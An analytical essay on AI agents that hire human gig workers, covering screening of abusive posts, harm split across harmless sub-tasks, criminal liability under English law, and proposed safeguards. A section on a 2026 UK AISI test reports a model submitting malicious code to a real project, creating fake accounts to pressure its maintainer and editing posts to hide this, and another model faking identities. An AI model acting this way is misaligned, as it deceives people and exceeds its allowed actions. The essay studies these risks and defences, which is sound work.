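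Some of the labels are also debatable. Mehta and Deshkumar both flagged a post asking someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man outside a club in Barcelona. Krook (2026) quotes its opening words in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*: "My human David needs someone to meet him today." Their concern was that software had apparently sent a stranger to a particular person at an exact place and time without human review. That is a fair worry about the method, but flagging such posts means their count includes some that probably did no harm.

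The worst posts were easy to recognise. Seven simple rules, based on keywords and on combinations such as many places at low pay, flagged 52 posts, of which Mehta and Deshkumar considered 51 abusive. The platform apparently had no such screening. However, they wrote the rules after labelling the same posts, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. They also acknowledge that posters could reword their requests. Checking each post separately also cannot detect harm that results from several posts that are harmless on their own.

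### What a tasker can't see

A nurse who doubts a dose can check the chart, call the pharmacy or ask a colleague, if there is time, but a tasker has only a few lines of text. Someone who photographs a building for a stranger usually doesn't know what the photograph is for and has no training to recognize an unusual request. The tasker can ask the requester, but the same agent may write the reply, so the answer is not an independent check.

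Asking whether a job is legitimate also costs taskers money, because the platform pays for completed work. A tasker who refuses a job gets nothing for it. The median price in February was $25 per worker. At that price, adding half an hour of checking to a one-hour job reduces the hourly pay from $25 to less than $17.

Taskers also could not rely on the site to identify who was giving the orders. It listed the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 posts, including every post made through a software interface.

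Even a careful tasker may be unable to prevent harm. Suppose a gardening club keeps its seedlings in a member's greenhouse, and the member goes on holiday and leaves an AI agent to deal with any problems.

- On Monday a neighbour reports a dripping tap. The agent hires Priya to turn off the water at a valve in the cellar, which also stops the greenhouse sprinklers.
- On Tuesday the forecast warns of a storm. The agent hires Tom to close the greenhouse's roof vents.
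- On Wednesday a friend who has been looking in on the plants says he is busy. The agent hires Lucy to collect his key and tell him that he needn't come.

Thursday is hot, and the seedlings die. Priya could have checked whether the tap was dripping, Tom whether a storm was coming, and Lucy whether the friend was busy, and each would have found that the agent was right. The mistake was in how the three jobs combined, and only the agent had a record of all of them.

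Nobody in this story meant harm, but someone who did could divide up a plan the same way. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, that harmful intent is hard to detect in a single sub-task and often appears only when someone combines the results.

Human criminals also tell their helpers as little as possible. But a person who hires three strangers for a scheme knows what the scheme is, and the police can question that person. When an AI agent does the hiring, there may be no human who knows the whole plan.

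### Innocent agents and Krook's scenarios

Criminal law already has a rule for people used in this way. An *innocent agent* commits the act without guilty knowledge because someone else is using them. Krook gives the example of an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder and did not convict his wife.

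The rule passes over the person who acted and finds the guilty person behind them. If an AI agent gave the order, the court finds something that is not a legal person and cannot have criminal intent under current law. It then has to look for a human further back. Krook, who mainly discusses English law, introduces the problem with three scenarios:

- **The agent goes too far.** A user asks an agent to make a lot of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register the company and organise meetings.
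- **Nobody knows who the user is.** The user has hidden their identity, so investigators cannot find out what they asked for.
- **Many agents are involved.** A user instructs a team of agents, which instruct other agents and eventually taskers, each of whom knows only a small part of the plan.

The innocent-agent rule fails most clearly in the first scenario, because the taskers may know nothing about the scheme, the user did not intend it, and the developer may not have foreseen it. When the user is unknown, a guilty person may well exist, but the police can't find them, which is a familiar problem with anonymous criminals. When many agents are involved, a user who intended the crime is guilty however long the chain, although the intention may be hard to prove. If the user did not intend it, the case is like the first scenario with more steps.

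Krook later adds two more scenarios, one with a user who deliberately orders a crime and one with a group of users, and considers the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the tasker in each of the five scenarios. Liability is clear in only one of the 20 combinations, that of the user who orders the crime. That count exaggerates the gap in liability, because five of the combinations concern the AI agent, which nobody expects a court to imprison, and because a victim needs only one responsible party in each scenario.

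Krook calls it unjust that a crime can happen without anyone being responsible. This is a legal form of the responsibility gap. But most serious offences require a guilty mind, so if nobody had one, there may have been no such offence. The people who lost money in the pyramid scheme could still sue for compensation. Deterrence is a better reason for concern. If ignorance is a complete defence, a user who suspects that an agent is breaking the law has a good reason not to ask where the money comes from. Offences based on recklessness can cover some of these users, because they knew of the risk and took it anyway.

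Ignorance also protects taskers, within limits. In *Johnson v. Youden* (1950), an English court held that a person must know at least the "essential matters" of an offence to be guilty of helping with it. Deliberately avoiding the truth may count as knowledge. This rule would protect Priya even if the agent had planned to kill the seedlings. It probably would not protect a person who attends job interviews under someone else's name after promising to be discreet.

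Still, a tasker may be the only person the police can find. Krook warns that investigators would then have a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible. Meta's engineer at least worked for a company that had to explain what happened, but a tasker working for an anonymous user could take the blame alone.

### Strict liability for people who know very little

Krook proposes strict liability for users and taskers when the risk is common knowledge, so a person could be guilty without having intended the harm or been careless. But Krook is more cautious when discussing taskers in detail, tying their guilt to what they knew and suggesting that courts may develop a duty to take reasonable care. For example, a tasker who agreed to receive a huge transfer of money without asking any questions would break that duty.

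Strict liability can make people more careful if there is a precaution they can take, but a hired worker who sees only one harmless part of a plan has no precaution except refusing the job. Suppose one in 1,000 photography jobs turns out to be part of a crime, and the penalty for the photographer is $30,000. The expected penalty is $30 per job, which is more than the typical pay of $25. Because workers can't tell which job is the harmful one, those who understood the odds would refuse all 1,000, including the 999 harmless ones, while those who didn't, or who badly needed the money, would accept them all.

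Existing law can be harder on freelancers than on employees. In Britain, driving without insurance is an offence even if the driver honestly believes the car is insured. An employee who drives someone else's car for work has a defence if they had no reason to doubt the insurance. A tasker whom an agent hires to move a car is probably not an employee, and so may be guilty even if they relied on an assurance that the car was insured.

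Limiting strict liability to commonly known risks, such as passing on money for a stranger, avoids some of this unfairness. But a tasker who takes such a risk would usually be liable anyway under an ordinary test of care or deliberate ignorance, so strict liability adds little except the conviction of people who had a good excuse.

The case against users is stronger. A user chooses the agent, gives it money and can limit its spending or insist on approving each hire. Krook compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who may be liable under English law even if they weren't careless. But that law makes the keeper pay compensation; it doesn't make them a criminal. Similarly, it would be fair to make the greenhouse's owner pay for the club's seedlings, but odd to prosecute them for going on holiday. An ordinary user may also know little more about the agent's faults than the taskers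 do, which is a reason to let the user recover the cost from the company that supplied the agent.

### The fake accounts and the software maintainer

An agent can also act through people without hiring them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether AI models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. The model then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code.

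The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, states that when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that there was no permitted way to complete the task. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that tested Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate, about 21%, applies only to this test and is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

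A tasker knows they are working for someone else, but the maintainer was supposed to believe that several people had independently looked at the code and liked it. Because one agent controlled all the fake accounts, their support was no evidence that the code was safe.

The maintainer was in a much better position to resist than a tasker. Maintainers know their projects, can read the code and have the authority to refuse a change, and this one earned nothing by approving it. One refusal does not show how often other maintainers would refuse. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. If the maintainer had approved the code, a fair judgement would have depended mainly on whether they had reviewed it as the project expected, and the deception would have counted in their favour.

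Asking the model whether its plan would hurt anyone might not have helped. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

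Other companies' models can behave similarly. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in entirely simulated tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers.

### Scientists who carry out an AI's experiments

People can also knowingly carry out a machine's plan, with good results. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, described Robin, a system of language-model agents that planned experiments on a common cause of blindness. Scientists did the laboratory work and gave the results to Robin, which analysed them and proposed what to test next.

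Robin identified ripasudil, a drug doctors already use for a different eye disease. In cultured cells, the drug strengthened a natural clean-up process that may help protect the retina. This makes it a promising candidate, but experiments on cells do not show that it would help patients.

These scientists followed a machine's plan, but they knew the plan's purpose and had the training to judge it. They could see how each experiment fitted into the plan, talk to colleagues and decline steps that looked unsafe. The experiments also tested the machine's ideas, so a wrong idea was likely to produce a disappointing result. If Robin's developers had sent one unexplained step to an outside laboratory, its staff's position would have been closer to that of taskers, however well trained they were.

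Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, conclude that automated laboratories are feasible under limited conditions but have not been shown to be reliable when left unattended. They also suggest that a laboratory system restricted to approved procedures may deserve more trust than an agent that seems less consequential but has unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

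### Safeguards for people who work for agents

The most useful safeguard would be to identify the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A tasker or an injured person needs to know who will answer for the job, and a label saying "AI" or "human" does not identify them. Krook discusses proposals to tie every agent to a human with a verified identity. People could get around this with false names or shell companies, and payment in cryptocurrency makes tracing harder. If the platform had to pay whenever it could not name the principal, it would have a reason to check the principal's identity.

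Platforms could also require agents to state the purpose of each task. An agent could lie, but the lie would at least be evidence that it had misled the tasker. Even a true statement may not help. "To stop a leak" accurately described Priya's job. It would have been more useful to show each tasker the other jobs the agent had arranged at the same address that week. Tom might then have asked whether it was wise to close the vents with the water off. Showing taskers these other jobs would reveal more about the user's life to strangers, so it makes most sense for jobs that could cause serious harm.

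Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that people approve high-risk posts before they are published. The reviewer should see all the agent's related jobs together, because the greenhouse plan would have passed three separate approvals. An AI model could do a first check, but it should not be the model that made the plan, because Mythos 5's stated judgement of harm predicted its behaviour poorly.

None of these measures helps a tasker who has doubts but needs the money. A platform could therefore pay taskers when they refuse a job. If taskers refused 2% of jobs and received $5 each time, the cost would average 10 cents per job. Some people would accept jobs only to refuse them, so the platform would have to ask for a reason and limit the number of claims. The reasons would also be useful, as they were for the developers of hospital protocols who studied why nurses had declined a dose. A refusal fee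 would not have saved the seedlings, because none of the three taskers had any reason to refuse.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a permanent record of every step in a chain of delegation, which can help establish who ordered what. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that follows or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. Software can't pay damages, so the first option works only if a company has agreed to pay on the agent's behalf. The second would put a person back in charge, but only if that person sees the whole plan and doesn't approve every request out of habit.

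Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework, parts of which would protect taskers. Its contracts would compensate them if a requester cancelled a task, let them renegotiate when circumstances changed, and provide insurance. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against using people merely to absorb liability.

Other parts of the framework could make a tasker's position worse. Agents are supposed to keep dividing a task until someone can check each piece. That makes it easier to confirm that Tom closed the vents, but harder for Tom to see why closing them was a mistake. Whoever takes on a task is also supposed to put down a deposit, and work is assigned using reputation scores. A tasker who might lose a deposit and a good rating has more reason to finish a job that seems wrong.
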